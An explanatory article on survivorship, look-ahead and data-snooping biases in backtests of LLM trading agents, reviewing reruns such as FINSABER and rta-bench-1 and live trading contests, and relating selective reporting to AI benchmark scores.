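# Survivorship and data-snooping biases in backtests of LLM trading agents, and what they imply for AI evaluation reports

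## What is a backtest, and how can choosing results afterwards mislead?

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. A program steps through old prices one day at a time, applies the strategy's rules and records the simulated trades. Investors run backtests before they risk money so that they don't have to trade for years to see how a strategy performs. Researchers now judge LLM trading agents in the same way. These programs give prices and news to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) and turn its replies into buy and sell orders.

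Two faults much older than language models can make a backtest overstate how well a strategy works. Survivorship bias comes from testing only on assets, runs or systems that lasted or succeeded. Data snooping means using the same data to choose among candidates and to judge the one chosen. Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) traces concern about snooping back to a 1933 paper by Alfred Cowles, who used simulations to study whether investment advisers did better than chance.

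### One decision, from prompt to order

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest called rta-bench-1 that replays three stretches of the US stock market: 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026. The agent starts with an imaginary $100,000 and can hold at most ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth market close, the program assembles a prompt describing the state of the market, the agent's cash and positions, and each of the 56 stocks. The entry for each stock includes recent returns, some technical indicators and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours. A fixed instruction tells the model that it manages a portfolio of US stocks and must answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

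The model returns a list of orders. An order might contain a stock's name, an instruction to buy it up to 10% of the portfolio, and a short reason. If the list is empty or the reply is not valid JSON, the portfolio stays unchanged until the next decision. The simulator fills each order at the next trading day's opening price and charges 0.05% of the trade, plus a tenth of the overnight gap between close and open, plus an allowance for the order's effect on the price. The agent makes roughly fifty such decisions a year.

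Someone chose nearly everything in that chain, including the 56 stocks, the five-day schedule and the wording of the instruction. Each time a researcher changes one of these choices and reruns the backtest on the same year, they produce another trial, meaning one more result they could pick for the report.

### Return, exposure and skill

The return is the percentage change in the portfolio's value over the period. It doesn't show how much the value fluctuated along the way, so most studies also report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computes the ratio from daily returns and multiplies it by the square root of 252, the approximate number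 of trading days in a year, to get a yearly figure. An agent that earns an average of 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1% a day, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8.

Whether 0.8 is good depends on the market baseline, which is the result an investor would have got by buying and holding the same stocks or an index. Wang uses SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

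Even a return above the baseline may owe nothing to picking good stocks. A portfolio that holds stocks rises and falls with the market, and analysts separate this part from the rest with a regression:

agent's excess return = alpha + beta × market's excess return + noise

Beta measures exposure to the market. A portfolio with half its money in an index fund and half in government bills has a beta of about 0.5, so it moves about half as much as the index. Alpha is the average return not explained by that exposure, and is the usual measure of stock-picking skill. Wang's version of the regression also adjusts for three styles of investing (leaning towards small companies, growth companies or recent winners), so that an agent gets no credit for a style anybody could buy cheaply.

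Losing less than the market doesn't necessarily show skill. In 2022, SPY lost 18.6%, while agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with company names and dates hidden lost only 3.7% on average. The agents kept most of their money in cash, so their average beta was 0.29. Their average alpha was −3.0% a year.

### How much a year of data can establish

A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate. The same strategy in another year, with the same true quality, would have produced a different number. The standard error measures the typical size of that scatter, and the t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, give the link between the t-statistic and the Sharpe ratio. For *T* daily returns,

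t = average excess return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √*T*)

The daily Sharpe ratio is the average divided by the standard deviation, so t is the daily Sharpe ratio times √*T*. Over *Y* years *T* is 252 × *Y*, and the factor √252 is the same one that turns a daily Sharpe ratio into a yearly one. That leaves a rule simple enough to use in one's head:

t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

The standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio is therefore about 1 ÷ √*Y*, which is about 1 with one year of data and about 0.5 with four. Researchers commonly ask for a t-statistic of 2 before they take a result seriously. Many investors would be glad to own a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, but it would need (2 ÷ 0.6)², or about eleven, years of data for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. Even then, the measured t-statistic would have only about an even chance of exceeding 2. An 80% chance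 would require about 22 years.

LLM trading agents are rarely tested for that long. Li and colleagues record that FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, was originally tested on five stocks over about six months. Its reported Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68, which is very high by fund management standards, but over half a year that corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.9.

The rule is approximate because it assumes that returns are independent from day to day and roughly bell-shaped, and real returns are neither. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the distribution of the estimated Sharpe ratio under several sets of assumptions and warned against routinely multiplying monthly ratios by √12. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, list five recurring errors, including making the same false assumption and ignoring how long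 a sample the test requires.

A bootstrap avoids some of these assumptions by estimating the scatter from the data. A computer draws days at random from the recorded returns, allowing repeats, until the new series is as long as the original, then computes its Sharpe ratio. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting ratios form an interval for the true value. Because neighbouring days in a market resemble each other, White draws blocks of consecutive days instead of single ones.

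Wang's bootstrap intervals agree well with the rule of thumb. Across 26 leaderboard entries, each covering about a year, the median width of the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9, close to the 3.92 implied by a standard error of 1. So a one-year Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 3.5. Alpha estimates are also noisy, with a standard error of about 7.2% a year in a single run, so an agent would have to beat the return expected from its exposures by around 14% a year to be distinguishable from noise.

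The p-value restates the t-statistic as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the strategy had no real edge. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. Harvey and Liu's example of a strong result is a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns, with a p-value of 0.0008. By contrast, Li and colleagues estimated an alpha of 6.6% for an agent called FinAgent on one set of stocks. The p-value was 0.345, which means an agent with no skill would get an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

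López de Prado and colleagues also warn against reading a p-value as the probability that the strategy is worthless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 strategies have a real edge. A test at the 5% level will pass about 50 of the 990 worthless strategies and at most 10 of the good ones. At least five in six of the strategies that pass are therefore worthless, even though each has a p-value below 0.05.

### Three faults with three remedies

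The random noise discussed so far can lower a strategy's backtest result as easily as raise it, but survivorship bias, look-ahead bias and data snooping usually raise it.

Survivorship bias arises when "failed or delisted firms are silently excluded" from a test (*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, 2026). Wang's own stock list has this bias, as the paper acknowledges, because its 56 companies were chosen from those that are large today. Held in equal amounts through 2020, they returned 40.1%, against 17.2% for SPY, but nobody could have drawn up that list in January 2020. Equal weighting may explain some of the gap, because SPY puts more money into bigger companies. But the gap shrinks to 6 points in 2022 and disappears in 2026, as we would expect if it came mostly from hindsight about which companies stay large. The remedy is to use point-in-time data, which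 records the market as it stood on each past date and includes companies that later disappeared. Li and colleagues, for instance, select stocks from the historical membership lists of the S&P 500.

Look-ahead bias is the error of letting a strategy use information that did not exist at the time of the simulated decision. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the closing price from 16:00, and the strategy trades on news five minutes before it comes out. Wang tested a simple rule that used no language model. The rule bought a stock for a day after a headline reported good earnings or a raised outlook, and bet against the stock after a bad headline. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on the 2026 data. It lost 0.067% per trade when Wang replayed the headlines by publication time and traded at the next open.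 The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close.

Replaying news by the minute keeps the timestamps correct, but a language model may still have read about the test period during training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ordering). For windows after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Showing the model real company names did not improve its forecasts for 2022, so recall does not necessarily lead to profit, but a tester can hardly count on that. The cleanest remedy is to test only on dates after the cutoff. However, a recent model leaves only a few months of such data, and by the arithmetic above, a decent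 strategy needs a decade.

Data snooping concerns which result reaches the reader. White illustrates it with a newsletter scam. The swindler writes to many people, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. If the scam starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks, and might well pay for the next. They really did receive those predictions, but they are misled because they never saw the wrong ones sent to other people.

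Unreported trials can make a backtest misleading. Harvey and Liu accept the ordinary p-value when a researcher starts from an economic theory and tests it directly, but not when the researcher explores hundreds of strategies and presents the most profitable. Even with ten independent strategies that have no edge, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is about 40%. With LLM trading agents, the same problem can arise from rerunning a single strategy. Pairs of Wang's runs with the same model and period but different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so reporting only the best of five seeds raises the result by several points without improving the agent.

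Researchers can address snooping by counting their trials and applying a multiple-testing correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of trials grows. They can also use a holdout, data kept out of all development and used only for the final test. A holdout works only once, because if the researcher adjusts the strategy after a disappointing result and tests it again, the holdout has become part of the search. This is hard to avoid in markets because, as White points out, there is typically only one history to test on. Li and colleagues, citing work by David Bailey and others, caution that standard holdout methods often fail to guard against snooping in finance.

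Each of these remedies fixes a different problem. Correcting for the number of trials would not have fixed the flaw in the calendar-date headline rule, which could have been the only rule its inventor tried. Perfect timestamps and a full list of dead companies do not correct the bias introduced when a researcher runs 200 prompts and publishes the result of one.

White defines data snooping as reusing data "for purposes of inference or model selection". This definition also applies to reusing an AI benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which developers score AI systems. A developer who scores twenty variants of a model on the same items and publishes the highest score has chosen after seeing the results, just as a researcher does when publishing the best of twenty backtests.

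## What happened when LLM trading agents were tested again on more stocks and years?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published a series of LLM trading agents whose backtests beat the market by wide margins. Four of them come up repeatedly in later work. FinMem has layered memory, and FinAgent can call outside tools and read price charts. In FinCon, a manager agent oversees several analyst agents. TradingAgents imitates a trading firm, with separate agents acting as analysts, traders and risk managers. The language models behind these agents are now old, so the results are historical, but they are the claims that later researchers set out to check.

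The original tests were small. The test sizes in this table come from Li and colleagues, and the results from their paper and a survey by Nguyen and Pham (2026), *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*.

| Agent | Assets | Length of test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 5 | 6 months | 61.8% gain on Tesla |
| FinAgent | 6 | 6 months | up to 92% a year, on Tesla |
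| FinCon | 8 | 8 months | gains on all eight stocks, from 17% to 83% |
| TradingAgents | 3 | 3 months | gains of 23% to 27%, with Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 |

*TradingAgents* (2024) reports a test of only three months, because each prediction took 11 calls to the language model and more than 20 to other tools. The highest Sharpe ratio was so far above what the developers expected that they went back through the agent's decisions to check the calculation. They found no error and attributed the result to how seldom prices fell back in those months.

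Over one quarter, Sharpe ratios of 5.6 to 8.2 correspond to t-statistics of about 2.8 to 4.1, so day-to-day noise is not the obvious explanation. But these t-statistics only compare the return with zero. They don't separate the agent's skill from a rise in the three stocks it traded (Apple, Alphabet and Amazon), or show whether January to March 2024 was a typical quarter.

FinMem's result has a different problem, data snooping. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that FinMem's developers chose the agent's risk setting because it earned the highest return during the test period. This choice would tend to inflate the result even if the agent never saw a future price.

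### FINSABER: from six months to twenty years

Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a backtest that covers 2004 to 2024. It uses daily prices for more than 7,000 US stocks, 15.7 million news records and the companies' official filings.

At the start of each year-long window, a selection rule picks stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 on that date, including those that were later delisted. Each trading strategy then handles each stock separately, deciding every day whether to buy, sell or hold it, and the researchers average the results. After that, the window moves forward a year and the rule picks stocks again.

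Li and colleagues used four rules to select stocks. The first picks five companies at random, the second picks the stocks with the strongest recent gains (momentum), and the third picks those with the steadiest prices. The fourth, from FinCon, favours stocks with a high past Sharpe ratio and a low correlation to the others. Reselecting stocks each year by a fixed rule gives researchers little opportunity to favour those on which an agent happened to do well.

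Before the broader test, Li and colleagues reran FinMem on four of its original stocks over its original test period, from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o.

| Stock | FinMem as reported | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
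| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

All eight reruns came out below the reported figure. If the runs differed only by luck, we would expect some to land above it, but there were other differences. Earlier papers did not give their exact trading costs or risk-free rates, so Li and colleagues had to choose their own, and a change of language model can change an agent's trades. In the reruns, both versions of FinMem made money on Tesla, which lost a fifth of its value, but did worse than buying and holding the stock on Netflix and Microsoft.

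Nguyen and Pham write that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss when FINSABER retested it. But the loss comes from the FinCon paper, which tested FinMem as a competitor to its own agent over a window two months longer, and Li and colleagues reprinted it. The loss still suggests that the 23% gain is fragile.

Li and colleagues next tested the same four stocks over two decades, or as far back as each stock's data went. FinMem still did well on Tesla, returning 42.2% a year against 37.8% for buying and holding, but on Netflix it returned 12.6% against 23.9%. The wider test is more informative because these four companies are famous for having succeeded.

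With five random stocks per window, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.315, compared with 0.094 for FinAgent and −0.253 for FinMem. FinMem lost 0.1% a year, while buying and holding earned 6.7%. The agents did better on momentum stocks. FinAgent earned 14.0% a year on them, the highest return of any strategy, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding. But its returns varied so much that its Sharpe ratio was only 0.104, compared with 0.384 for the market baseline.

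The gaps in the random-stock test are too large to dismiss as noise. Paired t-tests comparing each agent with buying and holding gave p-values of 0.000003 for FinMem and 0.0008 for FinAgent. These may overstate the evidence if the tests treated stocks from the same year as independent, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. Li and colleagues also estimated alpha for both agents on the momentum stocks and the steady stocks. None of the four estimates was statistically significant, and three were negative. FinMem traded far more than FinAgent and lost five to nine times as large a share of its money to commissions.

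Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too bold when they fall. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, against 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. The index lost at least 20% in only one year of the period, 2008, so the evidence about falling markets is thin. The ratios that year were −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem.

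FINSABER is also limited because it retests only two agents, and its long runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The model's training data probably covered much of the test period, although that should have helped the agents.

Li and colleagues also address data snooping only by testing on more stocks and years, without correcting for multiple testing. The missing correction matters little for comparing an agent with buying and holding, the obvious baseline to choose beforehand, but it matters more for their remark that simpler methods beat the agents. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.542 on momentum stocks, but it was one of a dozen conventional strategies in the test, and with that many, at least one will often look good by luck.

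Li and colleagues could not rerun FinCon because its code was not public, and they did not rerun TradingAgents either. Ye, Han and colleagues did reproduce TradingAgents, on five stocks over one year. Xu and colleagues give the result as a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after, and add that the published details are not enough to recompute either number. With a standard error of about 1, one year of data is too little to tell whether the agent has a small edge or none. But a true ratio anywhere near 5.6 is very unlikely, at least for those stocks in that year.

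Trading costs greatly reduce the returns of any agent that trades often. Nguyen and Pham put the cost of buying and then selling a stock at 0.1% to 0.2%. An agent that did so every trading day would lose 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year to these costs.

### rta-bench-1: newer models in three markets

Wang's rta-bench-1 repeats the runs with newer models. Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5) and Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. The models traded in the rising market of 2026, the long decline of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Some runs showed the real company names and dates, while others hid them. Wang analysed 91 runs in all.

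With names hidden, the six models' average returns in 2026 ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while SPY gained 12.1%. In 2022, all six lost less than SPY, mainly because they held a lot of cash. In 2020, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat SPY, returning 25.4% in a single run against SPY's 17.2%.

Wang's regression attributes most of the returns to exposure to the market and the three investing styles. In the median run, these exposures made up 78% of the total when the parts of the return are added by absolute size, and alpha made up the rest. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79.

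A single run's alpha is too noisy to rule out considerable skill, but the average over all the runs is stronger evidence against it. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which includes almost no positive values. However, all the runs cover the same three years, so we can't infer much from the interval about how the agents would do in a different kind of market.

Wang also looked for skill in individual trades, since each run contains many of them. He replaced the stock in each of the 9,101 buys and sells with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill should land at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs landed above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. Both counts are higher than chance predicts, but they are nearly equal, and reporting only the seven best runs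 would make the agents look skilled.

The agents timed the market badly in 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak on 19 February and 14% at the bottom on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they still had only 42% in stocks.

News headlines didn't help the agents either. Wang reran two of the models without news and compared each run with a matching one that had it. Returns changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies made no measurable difference. The agents did follow instructions, though. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average.

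A trend-following rule gave the strongest result for simple methods, making 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent. But it was one of five such rules that Wang tested, and the other four made between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, worse than most of the models. Nobody could have known in advance which of the five to follow. The 2020 figure is also partly due to a list of stocks chosen with hindsight.

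Wang's runs don't rank the models reliably either. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 percentage points apart, and runs of the same model with different seeds differed by 5.2 points on average, more than half as much. A leaderboard with one run per model would therefore rank many of them in the wrong order.

All six models are small or mid-size. Wang called each model once per decision, with one general prompt and no tools or long memory, and ran each Claude model with only one seed per period. An agent with better data or a stronger model might do better.

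### Trading in real time

In a live test, a model can't have memorized the test period. This matters because *Profit Mirage*, as Sury describes it in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that the best agents lost half their performance or more when tested on dates after the model's training cutoff. But a live test can't be rerun on the same days with a newer model, and it would take ten years to collect ten years of results.

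Several research groups built live tests in 2025, and Xu and colleagues describe the limits of three. LiveTradeBench feeds agents new market data as it arrives, but it simulates the portfolio and leaves out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Its test ran for 50 days, so an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2. Agent Market Arena tested four agent designs with each of five language models in August and September 2025, but on only two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. DeepFund ran on real-time data in March and April 2025, with a later extension, and also left out transaction fees. These tests address the problem of models remembering past market data, but they are too short and incomplete to establish a profit after costs.

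In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade cryptocurrencies under the same set of prompts for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The season ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the other four. Together the six lost about 30% of their money.

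80eight's blog post *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only Grok 4.2 made a profit in a later two-week round on technology stocks. Neither round was long enough to distinguish skill from luck. ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests that arenas like these may close quickly because the agents mostly lose money. If so, the arenas that stay open could become a biased sample too, because the losing ones would be missing.

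*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest live record. It covers two separate deployments, of 21 and 69 days, spread over about six months.

In the first, 3,505 users gave real cryptocurrency to agents that traded twelve memecoins, which are highly speculative tokens. Only 16% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account kept about half its money. The rules made it hard to profit, because every swap cost 2.3% and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token.

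The second deployment is a fairer test. Between 91 and 117 agents at a time traded contracts on cryptocurrency prices, mostly with imaginary money at live market prices. Over four days in August 2026, they made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the ordinary traders. Fees explain only part of the losses. From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000 at a common fee rate and would have lost $148,000 without fees.

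The paper-trading accounts also favored the agents, because they ignored some trading costs and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would. However, Barton and colleagues took their ordinary traders from a leaderboard, which may have made those traders look better by leaving out people who had already lost their money and quit.

Barton and colleagues compared eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine cohorts of agents, and found none whose returns were clearly above zero. They had earlier concluded that only two groups were profitable, but retracted the conclusion for both after checking which days each group had traded on.

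### Do stronger models do better?

Tests of stronger models are scarce, partly because of the price. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with three models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models, and compared each choice with the best result achievable. The models fell short by between 2.633% and 2.644% on average, and no difference between them was significant. Running Claude Fable 5 cost $204, while running one of the Qwen models cost $8. The replay covers only seven days and very short-term decisions, so it doesn't test whether a stronger model would be better at choosing investments to hold for months.

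In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in paper money to trade US markets from 1 to 9 October 2026. The agents used four strong recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The accounts gained 0.62% on average, while SPY gained 1.86%, and only 35 of the 200 beat it. Holding cash could explain some of the shortfall, so Fayaz and colleagues also compared each account with SPY held in the same proportion. The average account still trailed by 1.23 percentage points.

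Many of the 200 accounts held the same stocks, so they are weaker evidence than 200 independent accounts would be. All 50 Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Across all accounts, losses of about $112,000 on semiconductor stocks nearly cancelled a $122,000 gain on energy stocks. The result could have been considerably different if chip stocks had performed differently that week. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from seven trading days also has a standard error of about 6. Fayaz and colleagues designed the experiment to study how agents influence each other, and it is a weak test of whether strong models can invest.

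### Results in the agents' favour

Some tests report success. Nguyen and Pham list HedgeAgents, a system that traded bitcoin, large US stocks and currencies, with a 405% gain from 2021 to 2023. Its Sharpe ratio of 2.41 over those three years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 4.2, so noise alone is a poor explanation. Nguyen and Pham consider it the best evidence they found across different market conditions, but the gain excludes trading costs and the assets do not come from a point-in-time list. They also list QuantAgents, whose developers reported live Sharpe ratios of 1.76 to 2.02 on Chinese and Hong Kong stocks between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Because that period is nine months at most, these ratios correspond to t-statistics below 2.

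*AEL* (2026) accounts more carefully for costs in testing an agent that reviews its past decisions and adjusts its strategy. The agent's Sharpe ratio, averaged over five seeds, stayed above 1.3 after trading costs of 0.2%, while a simple momentum strategy reached 1.0. This is one of the better-supported favourable results, because it includes both costs and repeated runs. Still, the gap of 0.3 is small compared with the standard error of each ratio, which is about 1 for a year of data. Comparing the two strategies on the same days removes some of that noise.

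In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their paper-money account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4% for SPY, though it also fell further from its peak. The system combines language-model analysts with a method that buys stocks on momentum, but during those months fixed fallback rules replaced the language model's output. Jia and colleagues tested versions with a working language model only afterwards, by replaying the same period. Those versions also beat SPY, but the return was about the same when the researchers held the share of cash constant instead of letting the model's view of the market set it.

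## How does leaving out failed companies raise a backtest's return?

Suppose an investor puts the same amount of money into each of 100 stocks at the start of a year. Over the year, 90 of them gain 10%. The other ten lose 60% and are delisted, meaning they no longer trade on the stock exchange. The portfolio earns 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 60% = 3%. A researcher who later backtests the same year using a list of companies that still trade includes only the 90 survivors and reports a 10% return.

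The size of the error depends on how many companies are missing and how badly they did:

bias = share left out × (survivors' average return − missing companies' average return)

In the example this is 0.1 × 70, or 7 percentage points. The same formula applies to any average that omits failures, including an AI test score calculated after a developer has dropped the crashed runs. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* points out that leaving out failures also hides risk, because the missing companies account for many of the worst outcomes. In the example, the researcher sees no stock that lost money.

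Leaving out failed companies raises the backtested return of strategies that only buy stocks, as most LLM trading agents do. It would lower the return of a strategy that bet against weak companies.

An agent that picked at random from the 90 survivors would earn 10%, the same as buying and holding all 90, so comparing the two would show that the agent had added nothing. Comparing the agent with an index fund is less fair, because the fund held the failing companies while they failed.

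### What mutual funds show

Most established estimates of survivorship bias come from mutual funds. Fund companies tend to close or merge their poor performers, and many databases list only the funds still operating. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided this problem by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to work out what its investors received. Nguyen and Pham give the 1996 study's estimate of the bias as 0.9% a year.

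Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, assembled monthly returns for 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 of the funds had disappeared, at an average rate of 3.6% a year, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The missing funds were 35% of the total and trailed by 0.36 points a month, so the formula above gives a bias of 0.13 points a month, the same as the difference in the paper.

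That calculation gives a fund that lasted two years as much weight as one that lasted thirty. When Carhart and colleagues averaged the funds year by year instead, the bias depended on the length of the sample:

| Length of sample | Bias per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07% |
| 5 years | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 0.66% |
| 20 years | 0.94% |
| 34 years | 1.06% |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds usually close after several bad years. Suppose a fund closes if its combined loss over the last two years is large enough. A return from the final year of the sample has then been through only one review, while a return from an earlier year has been through two, because it also counts towards the next year's review. The earlier years are therefore missing more of their bad returns, and those years make up a larger share of a longer sample.

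Most LLM trading agents have been tested for less than a year, but the bias in those tests may still exceed 0.07%. That figure applies only if the researcher draws up the list of stocks when the sample ends. A researcher who chooses stocks in 2026 to replay the market of 2020 has six years of hindsight, however short the backtest is.

### How survivors can appear skilled

*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that survivorship can also make luck look like a repeatable skill. In a simple example, 100 cautious funds gain or lose 1% each year and 100 risky funds gain or lose 20%, with a coin toss deciding each result. Any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, the 100 cautious funds remain, along with about 25 risky ones that gained 20% both times. Among the survivors, the best funds of the first year are also the best of the second,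 although no manager had any skill. Brown and colleagues calculated that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence available at the time that past fund performance predicted future performance.

Leaving out failed funds can also make performance look less persistent. If funds close only after two bad years in a row, every surviving fund that lost money in the first year must have gained in the second, so losses seem to predict recoveries. Carhart and colleagues found that this effect was stronger than the opposite one in their data. Past winners were more likely to keep winning in the full sample than among the survivors alone. Leaving out closed funds therefore raised the measured average return of US funds but weakened the evidence that some managers were consistently better than others.

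If a backtest includes only companies that survived, a trading agent that buys volatile stocks will do well because the volatile companies that collapsed are missing. An agent that buys after a steep fall will also do well, because the companies that never recovered are missing. Either agent could, without any skill, beat buying and holding the same list of stocks, so using that list for the market baseline removes only part of the bias.

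### Why a few stocks are different

Subtracting 0.9% a year from every agent's return would not reliably correct for the bias. Xu and colleagues caution that estimates from funds do not transfer directly to backtests of stocks, and Nguyen and Pham expect the bias for individual stocks to be larger.

One reason is that a fund spreads its money over many companies, so even a bad fund rarely loses as much as a company that goes bankrupt. Also, most of the funds that disappeared had merged with another fund, which left their investors with shares in the combined fund, while shareholders of a bankrupt company may get nothing.

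Luck also matters much more in a small portfolio. Suppose an agent holds five stocks picked at random from the 100 in the first example. It has a 58% chance of avoiding all ten failures and earning 10%, a 34% chance of holding exactly one failure and losing 4%, and an 8% chance of holding two or more and losing at least 18%. The average over all such portfolios is still 3%, but none of them earns 3%, so subtracting an average bias tells us little about any one portfolio.

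*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2026) estimates the effect for individual stocks, using an index of 250 smaller Indian companies from 2016 to 2025. Today's members, held in equal amounts, returned 26.17% a year, while all 1,437 stocks that Ranse identified as members at some point returned 21.23%. The difference of almost 5 percentage points is more than five times the estimate for mutual funds.

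The Indian estimate is rough. The exchange doesn't publish past membership lists, so Ranse reconstructed them by ranking stocks by the value of shares traded each day, as a stand-in for company size. The broader portfolio includes every stock that was ever a member, rather than only the members on each date, so its selection also relies on some hindsight.

Only 16% of the 1,437 stocks had been delisted. About a third had become too small for the index, and another third had grown too large for it. Leaving out the companies that grew should have lowered the return of today's members, so the 5-point difference is the net effect of errors in opposite directions. The return rose by 23% but the Sharpe ratio by only 9%, from 1.063 to 1.160, which implies that today's members were also more volatile.

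### The missing final loss

Even with a complete list of companies, some of the bias remains if the price data stop too early. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, examined the Center for Research in Security Prices' database of US stock returns, which academics use widely. When a company was delisted for bankruptcy or another negative reason, the delisting generally surprised investors, so the last exchange price did not reflect the full loss. The database lacked a correct final return for most companies delisted for such reasons since 1962. Shumway found off-exchange (over-the-counter) prices for some of these companies, and the missing losses were large.

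Suppose that the ten failed stocks in the first example were down only 11% at their last exchange price, and then lost 55% of their remaining value after delisting, for a total loss of 60%. A backtest that includes all 100 companies but stops at the last exchange price would report an average return of 7.9% and miss most of the failed stocks' losses.

In *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data*, Shumway and Warther (1999) estimated that substituting −55% for each missing return on a stock delisted for poor performance would correct the bias in Nasdaq stocks. Earlier researchers had found that small companies on Nasdaq earned higher returns than large ones. After the correction, Shumway and Warther found no evidence that this had ever been true.

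### Hindsight in tests of LLM agents

Li and colleagues point out that researchers who test LLM agents often pick a few well-known stocks by hand, such as Tesla and Amazon. This requires much more hindsight than leaving out bankrupt companies, because thousands of companies survived without becoming famous.

Famous stocks can still fall during a test, as Tesla and Amazon both did in FinMem's original test period. Choosing stocks with hindsight matters more over longer periods, but it makes even a short test a poor guide to how the agent would do with an ordinary company.

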